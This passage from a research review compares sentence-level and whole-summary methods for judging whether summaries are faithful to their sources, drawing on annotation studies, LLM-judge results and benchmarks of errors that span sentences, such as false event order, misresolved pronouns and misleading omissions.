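A judge can score whole summaries accurately and still miss some of their errors. If a summary in *LongNovel* contains three errors, a judge that detects only one can still give the low score that counts as a correct detection. The paper also checked the judges' explanations against the known errors. GPT-5.2-chat identified 82.8% of the numerical errors but only 36.3% of the errors in the order of events.

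*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap between noticing and locating errors. On moderately difficult texts, models recognised 76.7% of the texts that contained a hallucination, but their average F1 score for marking the hallucinated words was only 39.5%. F1 combines the share of marked errors that are real with the share of real errors that are marked. The two figures measure different things, and F1 also penalises a model for marking slightly too many or too few words. Still, the gap is large enough that detection rates are a poor guide to how well a model can locate errors.

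A language model judge can look for individual errors without receiving the summary in pieces. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four language models from 2024 to read a source and its summary and describe every inconsistency. Their benchmark has 1,405 pairs of sources and summaries, with 2,131 known errors. A description can cover errors that are hard to mark as a span of text, such as a summary that gives two astronauts the same age when that age is wrong for only one of them.

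Describing a summary's errors directly, after step-by-step reasoning, gave an average F1 of 0.60. Splitting the summary into separate facts, checking each fact and merging duplicate errors gave 0.55. Most of the gap comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 0.57 with the direct method and 0.42 with splitting. The other three models averaged about 0.61 and 0.59, and one of them, Llama 3.1, did slightly better with splitting. The results therefore give little reason to prefer either method for accuracy, though the direct method is simpler.

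The form of answer requested from the models had a clearer effect. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked only whether a summary was consistent, the models missed many errors. F1 on the same yes-or-no task was higher when the models were asked to list errors and any summary with a listed error was counted as inconsistent. The models read the same text in both cases, but asking for a list may make them search more thoroughly. Similarly, Jacovi and colleagues found that judges caught more ungrounded responses when they labelled each sentence before giving a verdict. A different prompt may therefore provide some of the benefit of sentence-level checking without splitting either text.

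Listing errors doesn't remove every cause of missed errors. The models most often missed information that was true but absent from the source, such as the correct name of an asteroid that the source left unnamed. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o detected 88.1% of the replacements. Its knowledge had apparently made the true details seem supported. Checking a smaller unit of text might not prevent this.

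Results for newer models are mixed even when the whole task fits into one prompt. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite as judges of answers to questions. Each judge compared an answer with a trusted one, either by listing and checking the claims in the answer or by assessing it as a whole.

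When the wrong answers were common misconceptions, claim-by-claim checking was 0.5 to 3.3 points more accurate than judging the whole answer, and the difference was statistically significant for two judges. On another dataset, ASQA, where the faulty answers left out half of the required information, judging the whole answer was 7.3 to 15.5 points more accurate, because a list of the claims in an answer doesn't show what is missing. Faithfulness concerns what a summary says and not what it leaves out, so the misconceptions are the closer comparison, and for the strongest judges the choice of method made little difference there.

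Current models can also judge single sentences well. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to split news summaries into sentences and rewrite each one to make sense alone, for instance by replacing a pronoun with a name. GPT-5.5 then checked each sentence against the article. Its labels matched human ones for 94% of 880 sentences from 90 summaries. At that rate, about 45% of the summaries would contain at least one disagreement if disagreements were independent. The study did not test judging whole summaries, so it provides no evidence that splitting them helped.

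### How the human labels affect the choice of metric

Even with good sentence scores, researchers have to decide how to combine them, and the rule that looks best depends on the human labels. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang and colleagues had five language models label each sentence in four collections of summaries. They compared the mean and the minimum of these labels with the existing human label for each whole summary.

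On two of the collections, the mean matched the human labels better than the minimum did for all five models. On HaluEval, for instance, the largest model's correlation with the labels was 0.47 using the mean and 0.39 using the minimum. On the other two collections, the mean did better for three of the five models, and many of the differences were small.

One reason is that the minimum is more sensitive to a model's false alarms. Another is that people may accept a summary if most of its sentences are supported, in which case a metric that averages will agree with them more often than one that applies the strict rule correctly. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of the models' sentence labels by hand and concluded that the models made too few mistakes to fully explain the pattern.

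A metric can also do better on small pieces because it is tested against human ratings made in a similar way. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) reports that a language model agreed much better with people when it scored each point of a dialogue summary separately and averaged the scores than when it scored all the points together. But people had rated the summaries in a similar way, and the researchers had averaged those ratings too, which the paper acknowledges may explain the result.

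## How people judge sentences and whole summaries

The choice of unit also affects the human judgements that researchers use to test metrics. Someone who gives one verdict on a long summary has to check every statement and then decide how much each error should count. Judging one sentence at a time makes each decision simpler but requires many more decisions.

### One rating or many small judgements

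*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers that tested models on datasets with summaries averaging at least 150 words. Only 44 of them had people evaluate the long summaries. Of those 44 papers, 37 collected judgements of whole summaries, and only 12 reported how well the annotators agreed.

Krishna and colleagues then compared two ways of judging the same 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset and the rest of biomedical articles from PubMed. In the first, three people gave each summary an overall rating, from 1 to 100 for SQuALITY and on a five-point scale for PubMed. In the second, three people decided whether the source supported each small unit of the summary, and the score was the share of supported units. Sentences held too much information to serve as units, so the researchers split them at conjunctions and punctuation,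 usually into clauses.

The table shows how much the annotators' scores for the same summary differed, as an average standard deviation on a 100-point scale. For the last row, the researchers stopped the models from copying six-word sequences from the article.

| Summaries | Overall rating | Clause-sized units |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

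The closer agreement made later estimates more certain. Krishna and colleagues repeatedly resampled the annotators to see how much the results depended on who judged. On PubMed, the uncertainty in the correlation between automatic metrics and human scores averaged 0.15 with small units and 0.35 with overall ratings. On SQuALITY, both methods still ranked the systems in the same order, with human-written summaries first, a model called BART-DPR second and BART third. With only three systems to rank, this is a weak test of whether the unit affects a leaderboard.

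Annotators can save time by judging only some of the units. When each annotator judged a random half, the rank correlation with the full scores was between 0.78 and 0.89, where 1 means the same order. The paper's abstract gives only the upper figure. The spread between annotators rose by 30 to 40%. On PubMed, overall ratings had a smaller spread than unit-based scores when annotators judged 30% of the units or fewer. Sampling also works poorly for summaries with few errors, since a random half of the units has a 50% chance of missing a lone error.

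### How much of the agreement comes from averaging

Averaging many judgements reduces the spread even if each judgement is no more reliable than an overall rating. If an annotator's random errors on m units are independent, each with standard deviation s, their average has a standard deviation of s/√m.

The study's own figures allow a rough check. All three annotators agreed on 82% of the SQuALITY units. Suppose each annotator independently gives the wrong label with probability q. Then

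(1 − q)³ + q³ = 0.82

which gives q ≈ 0.064. The standard deviation of one judgement is √(q(1 − q)), or about 24.5 points on a 100-point scale. At about ten words per unit, a SQuALITY summary of average length has about 24 units, so random errors alone would give its score a standard deviation of 24.5/√24, or 5 points. The observed figure of 6.8 is a little higher, perhaps because some annotators were consistently stricter than others. By this estimate, a judgement of one unit is no steadier than an overall rating, and most of the improvement comes from making 24 of them.

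That still helps anyone who wants a stable score, but so would averaging more overall ratings. Reducing 18.5 to 6.8 this way would take seven or eight independent raters per summary. Krishna and colleagues did not compare the two methods with equal annotation effort.

The annotators differed as well. The overall ratings for SQuALITY came from an earlier study, in which the raters were professional writers and editors who had also helped create the dataset. Other freelancers, who had passed a test in spotting planted errors, judged the small units. For PubMed, Krishna and colleagues collected both sets of judgements, but again from different people. The comparison therefore changes the unit, the scale and the annotators at the same time.

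Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, avoided the last problem by having the same physicians use both methods. Six physicians judged 300 answers to patients' questions, with three physicians per answer. The study measured agreement with Randolph's kappa,

κ = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where a is the observed rate of agreement and k is the number of possible labels. A value of 0 means agreement no better than random labelling, and 1 means complete agreement.

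For medical correctness, kappa was 0.74 for whole answers and 0.90 for single sentences. Bologna and colleagues also converted each physician's sentence judgements into one verdict per answer, failing any answer with an incorrect sentence. Kappa for these verdicts was 0.88, and averaging can't explain this because the rule involves no averaging. However, the whole-answer judgements had three possible labels and the converted verdicts only two, which makes agreement easier. Their kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 83% and 94%, respectively.

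Judging by the sentence improved agreement on correctness but lowered it on relevance, where agreement was 0.71 for whole answers and 0.32 for sentences. Relevance depends on how an answer's sentences work together, while a factual error is usually confined to one statement. Physicians judged correctness against medical knowledge, not a source, but faithfulness also involves checking particular statements, so sentence-level judging probably improves agreement on it too. Sentence-level judging took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for whole-answer judging, even though physicians judged at most six sentences of each answer.

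### When annotators agree and are wrong

Annotators can agree because they have all missed the same error. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) looked for such errors in 96 model-written summaries of 32 short stories from Reddit. They compared three protocols. In the first, three freelancers labelled every sentence and explained each error they found, and a summary failed if at least two of them marked the same sentence. In the second, three of the researchers labelled whole summaries and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. In the third, GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three other freelancers read the list before labelling the whole summary.

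The researchers then merged the results, accepting every error from the first two protocols and removing those marked by mistake in the third. This left 60 unfaithful summaries and 36 faithful ones. The table uses Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often annotators use each label.

| Protocol | Agreement (kappa) | Unfaithful summaries found | Faithful summaries wrongly failed |
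|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, by sentence | 0.85 | 35 of 60 | 0 of 36 |
| Researchers, whole summary | 0.27 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 36 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's list, whole summary | 0.23 | 50 of 60 | 15 of 36 |

The protocol with by far the best agreement found the fewest unfaithful summaries. Subbiah and colleagues write that it found only two thirds of the errors, though 35 of 60 summaries is 58%. The missed errors were often small. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then insults her, but the summary says the same man did both. Only the freelancers who had GPT-4's list caught this error.

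Subbiah and colleagues recommend judging sentences or claims when precision matters. When coverage matters, they recommend adding a protocol like the one with GPT-4's list and then filtering out its false alarms. The evidence on precision is weaker than the evidence on coverage because the merged set, which served as the answer key, accepted everything the first two protocols found. Any mistakes they made were therefore counted as correct, and the table shows no false alarms for them.

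The study also doesn't show that people find more errors when they judge whole summaries, because the protocols also differed in expertise, discussion and outside help. In an earlier trial that gives a closer comparison, four freelancers from the same hiring platform judged whole summaries and passed 64% of them, almost the same as the 63.5% that passed when freelancers judged by sentence. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, passed 97%. The pass rate therefore depended much more on who the annotators were than on whether they judged sentences or whole summaries.

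Incomplete labels can also make an automatic checker look better than it is. A checker built on GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 67% against the freelancers' sentence-based labels, close to the researchers' 69%. Against the merged labels, the checker scored 65% and the researchers 86%. The researchers' score rose partly because their own labels went into the merged set.

Benchmarks with one human label per summary contain missed errors too. In their study of averaging, Zhang and colleagues found that all five language models had flagged a sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, depending on the collection. The researchers checked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. It is unclear whether the original annotators overlooked these errors or considered them too minor to fail the summary. Judging each sentence separately could help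 with oversights, but annotators who tolerate small errors also need a clearer rule about which errors count.

### Why clinicians judged phrases

People can miss an error in a sentence, just as they can in a summary. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with claims inside sentences, people's sentence labels matched the average of the claim labels better than the lowest claim label, for every model on both datasets tested. Some sentences that people had labelled faithful contained unsupported claims.

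Adams and colleagues rejected sentences as the unit for their 2023 study of hospital summaries because they found in pilot tests that many were too long and held too much information for a single label. Entities were too small a unit, and automatically extracted ones were noisy and incomplete. Software for parsing grammar was also unreliable on clinical notes.

The researchers therefore picked out phrases by hand, including conditions, medications, procedures, treatments and actions such as "discharged to home". The 29 summaries contained about 786 such phrases, or 3.2 per sentence.

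At the 18% phrase error rate reported earlier, about 47% of sentences with 3.2 phrases would contain at least one mistake if mistakes were independent. A strict sentence label would then fail nearly half the sentences, although 82% of the phrases were correct.

Phrase-level judging has its own drawbacks. The six clinicians needed about ten hours for 29 summaries, on top of the time the researchers spent choosing the phrases. The software let clinicians mark only those phrases, so they could record an error only if they could attach it to one of them.

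### Building datasets from sentence labels

Recent datasets use sentence-level annotation to record more than whether a summary is faithful. *Where Did That Come From?* (Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) links summary sentences to the relevant parts of the source. Ding and colleagues built the VeriGray dataset for their study of disputed background knowledge. *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization* (Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi, 2026) labels summaries of BBC news articles.

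| Dataset | Size | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernst and colleagues | 300 summaries | Links to source sentences, of five types | Overlap of 0.47 between links; kappa of 0.69 for the type |
| VeriGray | 412 summaries, 2,044 sentences | Seven classes | Annotators settled labels through review |
| Tanaka and colleagues | 390 summaries, 1,938 sentences | Four classes, with several allowed per sentence | Kappa of 0.51 with review, 0.39 without |

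Most attribution datasets link a sentence to its source only if the source supports it. Ernst and colleagues also link unsupported sentences. If a summary said that the Harbour Street library would close on Tuesday but the article said Monday, the link would lead to the article's sentence about Monday. Other links lead to a near match or to the place where a reader would expect to find the information. A sentence gets no link if nothing in the source is more relevant than the rest. Among the unsupported sentences that two experts classified, 11% contradicted the source, 36% had a near match, 36% had only a place where a reader would expect the information, and 17% had no link.

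The overlap of 0.47 is the number of source words that both annotators selected, divided by the number that either selected. Annotators usually chose the same central sentences but disagreed about how much of the surrounding text to include. An expert who checked a sample judged 94% of the links correct.

These links can speed up later checking. Four research students judged 76 summary sentences, with or without the linked source sentences highlighted. The highlights cut the average time per sentence from 108 to 76 seconds, and balanced accuracy rose from 78% to 82%. But people had made these links by hand, and the time saved doesn't include that work. In a smaller test with links from Gemini 2.0, the time fell from 118 to 86 seconds, but accuracy also fell, from 77% to 68%. The students found Gemini's highlights less focused, often running over several paragraphs.

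Krishna and colleagues found almost no benefit from highlights, perhaps because annotators learn the source as they work. On the first five units of a summary, hand-made highlights cut the time from 116 to 60 seconds. Ernst and colleagues suggest that the highlights in that study were poor, but this seems a weaker explanation, because even hand-made ones barely changed the median time per unit (40 seconds, against 41 without highlights). The students in the newer study judged only two or three sentences per summary, so they had little chance to become familiar with the source.

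VeriGray has separate classes for two kinds of dispute: sentences that need outside knowledge, described earlier, and sentences with more than one reading. For example, one summary says that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move. Fewer than 1% of sentences fall into this second class. The remaining classes separate explicit from implicit support, contradictions from fabrications, and sentences with no facts from all the others.

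Two graduate students annotated VeriGray. One labelled each sentence and the other reviewed it, then both rechecked most of the labels that at least one of five language models disputed. The final labels therefore don't measure how often two people working alone would agree. Ding and colleagues also used automatic highlights to help the annotators find evidence. The drop in accuracy with Gemini's highlights is a reason for caution here, although the review steps should have caught some of the resulting mistakes.

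In the Japanese dataset, six students chose among the labels faithful, intrinsic hallucination, extrinsic hallucination and paraphrase error (rewording that subtly changes the meaning). For 270 of the summaries, they could revise their labels after seeing how the others had voted. Agreement on whether a sentence was faithful was higher for these summaries than for the other 120. Seeing other people's votes can help annotators correct oversights, but it can also lead them to follow the majority, and a higher kappa could result from either.

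Some disagreements came from differences in what the annotators knew. One summary replaced Weibo, a Chinese social network, with WeChat, a different service. Two students called this an extrinsic hallucination, two called it a paraphrase error and two called it faithful. The dataset leaves 188 sentences like this unresolved, about 10% of the total, but keeps the labels for the other sentences in the same summaries, which would be impossible if each summary had a single label.

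In 149 of the unresolved sentences, only one of the six students saw a problem. Tanaka and colleagues did not count these sentences as faithful, because annotators easily overlook errors. Under the protocol for story summaries, a sentence that only one of the three freelancers marked would have passed. A sentence-level dataset therefore needs a rule for combining annotators' judgments, and a rule that requires two votes will discard some real errors that only the most careful reader noticed.

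## Errors that no single sentence contains

A summary passes a strict sentence-level check if the source supports every sentence in it. The strongest argument for judging the whole text is that such a summary can still mislead, because readers also draw conclusions from the order of the sentences, what a pronoun seems to refer to, and what the writer left out.

### Three misleading summaries

Suppose the local newspaper later prints another article about the Harbour Street library:

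> The council cut the library's opening hours in March. Visits fell by a third over the summer. Councillor Joan Pike had proposed the cut. The librarian, Ruth Hale, had opposed it. She resigned in September. Inspectors have since found asbestos in the roof, but they say it is sealed and harmless. About 300 children use the library each week.

Each of these summaries could mislead someone who hasn't read the article:

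| Summary | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Visits to the library fell by a third. The council cut its opening hours. | The council cut the hours because fewer people were coming. |
| Councillor Joan Pike proposed cutting the library's hours. She resigned in September. | Pike resigned. |
| Inspectors found asbestos in the library's roof. About 300 children use the library each week. | The children are in danger. |

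A scorer that compares one sentence at a time with the article will accept all six sentences. The mean and the minimum are both 1 for every summary, so changing the aggregation rule doesn't help.

In the summary about visits, the error is in the implied link between the sentences, which the scorer never checks. In the summary about Pike, "She resigned in September" matches the article word for word, but in the article "she" is Hale. The asbestos summary omits the inspectors' reassurance, which the scorer doesn't look for because neither sentence mentions it.

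The summary about Pike plainly contradicts the article. The one about visits only suggests a false cause, and a careful reader might not infer it. The article supports everything in the asbestos summary, even when we read the summary's sentences together, so that summary is unfaithful only under a broader definition of faithfulness that covers the impression a text leaves.

### True events in a false order

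*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests whether automatic checkers notice a false order of events. In the opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence.

They started with 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts. GPT-4o mini broke each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new text one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the ones before it. The amount of shuffling is

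shuffle degree = (pairs of events in the wrong order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where n is the number of events. Ten events make 45 pairs. The easiest level of the benchmark reverses 80 to 90% of the pairs, while the hardest reverses only 5 to 15%, or three to six pairs out of 45. Two people checked 200 of the shuffled texts between them. At every level, they judged that at least 98% kept the original events and at least 96% changed the meaning.

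The table shows how well different checkers separated the true summaries from the shuffled ones. Each figure is the percentage chance that a true summary scores higher than a shuffled one, so guessing gives 50.

| Checker | Unit | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Claims | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| SummaC-ZS | Sentences | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
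| SummaC-Conv | Sentences | 56.5 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Whole text | 61.1 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | Claims and their order | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore and the whole-text judge both used GPT-4o mini, so FActScore scored almost 14 points lower because it checks claims separately, not because its model was weaker. SummaC-Conv and AlignScore did slightly better than guessing, but perhaps not because they detected the change in order. ROUGE-1, which counts single words regardless of order, scored 54.0, so the shuffled texts probably also differ slightly from the originals in wording.

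DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates events from descriptions, whose order doesn't matter, and checks each of them against the source. It then compares the order of the supported events in the source with their order in the summary:

score = α × E × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × D

where E and D are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and α is the share of all the facts that are events. In the summary about library visits, the article supports both events, but their order is reversed. The shuffle degree is therefore 1 and the score is 0.

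On average, DoveScore beat the best whole-text judge by only one point, and at the hardest level it did slightly worse. This may be partly because its formula averages over pairs of events, which hides a single serious error just as averaging over sentences does. If every event in a text is supported but 10% of the pairs are reversed, the text still scores 0.9, even if one of those reversals turns a cause into an effect.

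### Summaries made of copied sentences

MontageLie's errors are deliberate, so the benchmark can't show how often summarisers make them. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, looked for natural errors in 1,600 summaries, which 16 extractive systems had made from 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The systems copied every sentence or part of a sentence from the article, so a sentence-level check should find almost nothing wrong. Two annotators examined each summary, and 30.3% of the summaries had at least one of these problems:

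| Problem | Meaning | Share of summaries | Does the article entail the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A pronoun or similar phrase refers to something different in the summary | 3.9% | No |
| Incomplete coreference | A pronoun or similar phrase has no clear referent | 15.4% | Usually |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or sentence fragment makes a false connection | 1.1% | No |
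| Incomplete discourse | A word such as "but" has nothing to connect to | 10.7% | Usually |
| Other misleading information | The choice of content leaves a false impression | 4.9% | Yes |

One article reports that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest but leave rubbish there, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to collect it. A summary left out that climbers leave rubbish but kept "that's why", so the trip appears to be a response to the failed climbs. Another summary joined two fragments, which suggests that 200 climbers died while cleaning up.

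The 30.3% figure overstates how often the summaries are false. Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse make a summary conflict with the article, and these affect at most 81 summaries, or about 5%. Most of the other problems make a summary confusing. Judgements of misleading content were also subjective. At least one annotator called 149 summaries misleading, but both agreed on only 79 of them. But the study would have missed the error in the summary about library visits, because it kept sentences in their original order and ignored connections that no word signals.

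These rates may not apply to current language models, which write their own sentences and can replace a pronoun with a name, but abstractive models make such errors too. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) found that coreference errors were one of the two most frequent kinds in model-written CNN/DailyMail summaries. Coreference and linking errors also made up a larger share of errors in the two newest models, BERTSum and BART, than in the older ones. The newer models had improved mainly by making fewer mistakes within single statements. Revising one sentence at a time can introduce the same problem, as in the hospital summary that reported "no further episodes" of something it had never mentioned.

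Existing metrics correlated poorly with the number of problems people found in the copied summaries: −0.04 for ROUGE-2, 0.05 for DAE, 0.11 for FactCC, 0.17 for QuestEval and 0.37 for BERTScore. No metric's correlation with incorrect coreference alone exceeded 0.09. FactCC checks sentences and DAE checks grammatical relations within them, so neither is designed to find errors between sentences.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal built a metric, ExtEval, to detect these problems directly. One part uses a program to work out what each pronoun refers to in the article and in the summary, then flags any difference. Other parts check for linking words that appear without the sentence they depend on, and for a change in sentiment. ExtEval had a correlation of 0.54 with the human labels, but the annotators had seen the same program's output as coloured highlights, which could have made their labels more like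 the metric's. It flagged 32 references as incorrect, and 28 of them were, but it missed more than half of the incorrect references that people found.

### How a benchmark can hide these errors

In *TOFUEVAL*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) had professional linguists label almost 4,000 sentences from summaries of interviews and council meetings. A summary counted as faithful if every sentence in it was labeled faithful. The task was already complex, so the researchers did not ask the linguists to record errors spanning more than one sentence. A summary whose only error was to put events in the wrong order would therefore count as faithful, and a metric that caught the error would be scored as wrong.

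Tang and colleagues also report that language model judges did better on whole summaries when they assessed each sentence and combined the verdicts than when they assessed the summary at once. This benchmark favours that method because its human labels for whole summaries were also combined from sentence labels. It also leaves out the errors on which whole-text judging has the clearest advantage.

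### Scoring sentences in context

A defender of sentence-level scoring can reply that these failures come from hiding the rest of the summary, and that the sentence is still a suitable unit. Pagnoni and colleagues asked annotators to label one sentence at a time with the whole summary in view. Their categories included coreference errors and false links between statements, so annotators could record a problem with "She resigned in September" as an error in that sentence. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) gives a language model judge similar instructions.

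The checker can also rewrite each sentence or claim so that it stands alone. For the summary about Pike, this gives "Joan Pike resigned in September", which the article contradicts. The rewriter has to use the summary to find out who "she" is. If it used the article, it would write "Ruth Hale resigned in September", and the error would disappear. *Molecular Facts* (2024) similarly defines a claim's meaning by the response it appears in.

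The rewriting method can change scores considerably. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) applied FActScore to biographies from 12 language models. The average score was 33.0% with the extracted claims as they stood and 46.0% after rewriting. The increase doesn't prove that the second score is more accurate, because rewriting can add details that lead a checker to reject a true claim. For example, "He was a director" may become "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". Wanner and colleagues therefore also tested a version that gives the checker the rewritten claim as context but asks it to judge only the original.

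A name alone may not be enough to identify the person a claim is about. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models to write biographies for names shared by several people. In one biography, Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth year is a swimmer's and the death year is an American football coach's. Each claim is true of someone called Dick Hanley, so the biography scored 100% on FActScore.

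D-FActScore groups the claims a reader would take to be about one person and checks them together against that person's Wikipedia page. In human evaluations, Llama-2-13B-chat scored 94.8% on FActScore and 78.4% on D-FActScore, while Tulu scored 91.9% and 83.2%. Checking the claims together reversed the ranking. The size of the effect depends on the names, which were deliberately ambiguous, and the method still judges single claims, with the right context added.

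Adding context is less reliable for the summary about library visits. If the second sentence were "The council then cut its opening hours", a rewriter could turn "then" into "after visits fell", and the article would contradict the result. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) attaches details such as time, cause and sequence to a claim and checks them separately, which would work well for that version. But the original summary has no such word, so a rewriter that adds only what the text states would leave the sentence unchanged. The checker needs to test the order the summary implies separately, as DoveScore does.

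Looking at neighbouring sentences or resolving references within the asbestos summary can't recover the missing reassurance, because it appears only in the article.

### Whole-text judges miss these errors too

A judge given the whole text can still miss an error between sentences. The best whole-text judge on MontageLie scored 64.2, much closer to the score for guessing than to a perfect 100. GPT-4o mini is an older, small model, but newer models also have trouble with time.

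*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could work out how events in narrative passages relate in time. GPT-6-Luna had an average F1 of 0.37 on passages that narrate events in order and 0.19 on the others. The task requires identifying exact relations, such as whether two events overlap, so it is harder than detecting that two events have been swapped. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a capable model will detect events given in the wrong order.

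Judges also miss omissions. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared news previews, each consisting of a headline and an image, to the full articles. The previews were accurate, but half of them left out something that changed how a reader would understand the event. Given both the preview and the article, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL caught 42% of the misleading previews, and the 235-billion-parameter version caught 76%. Both accepted about 95% of the harmless ones.

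Li and colleagues improved the smaller model by training it to compare what a reader would understand from the preview alone with what the full article supports. It then caught 88% of the misleading previews but accepted only 84% of the harmless ones. The test may be easier than real use, because the dataset kept only previews on which two language models agreed. Still, asking what a reader would conclude seems more useful than asking only whether a text is accurate. For the asbestos summary, this method would compare "the children may be in danger" with "the inspectors found no danger".

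Another approach starts from the source. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change one fact in the source and measure how much less probable the summary becomes:

effect = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

where ℓ is the average log probability of the summary's tokens, S is the summary, X is the original source and X′ is the changed one. If changing "harmless" to "dangerous" in the library article hardly affects the probability of the asbestos summary, the summary probably leaves that fact out.

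On 80 pairs of summaries, one with a chosen fact and one without it, the probability method scored between 76 and 83 on the scale used for MontageLie, depending on the model. The best method that used only the texts scored 64. Repeatedly asking a model whether the summary omitted something scored 55, perhaps because every summary omits something. The probability method is sensitive to wording, and correcting for this lowered its scores to between 59 and 62. It also needs someone to choose the fact to test, so it can't identify which omissions matter.

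*OmitEHR* (2026) addresses that choice for hospital records. Its detector learns from past summaries which sentences in the notes clinicians tend to include, then lists important ones that a new summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed the results for 25 admissions. On average, each summary had 5.6 omissions that at least one of them confirmed as meaningful. This method also works sentence by sentence, but it judges the source rather than the summary. A meaningful omission doesn't always mislead, so someone still has to consider the impression that the remaining text gives.

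A single score for the whole text would be a poor replacement for sentence scores, because it would miss many errors between sentences and make errors within them easier to overlook. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that some summaries people had labelled faithful as a whole contained unsupported sentences.

There is a stronger case for using a whole-text score alongside sentence scores. Sentence checks can handle the summary about Pike if they use the summary to work out what its pronouns refer to. The summaries about visits and asbestos need a judgement of what a reader would conclude about causes, sequence and risk. That judgement should have its own score, because averaging it with the scores of many supported sentences would hide the error.
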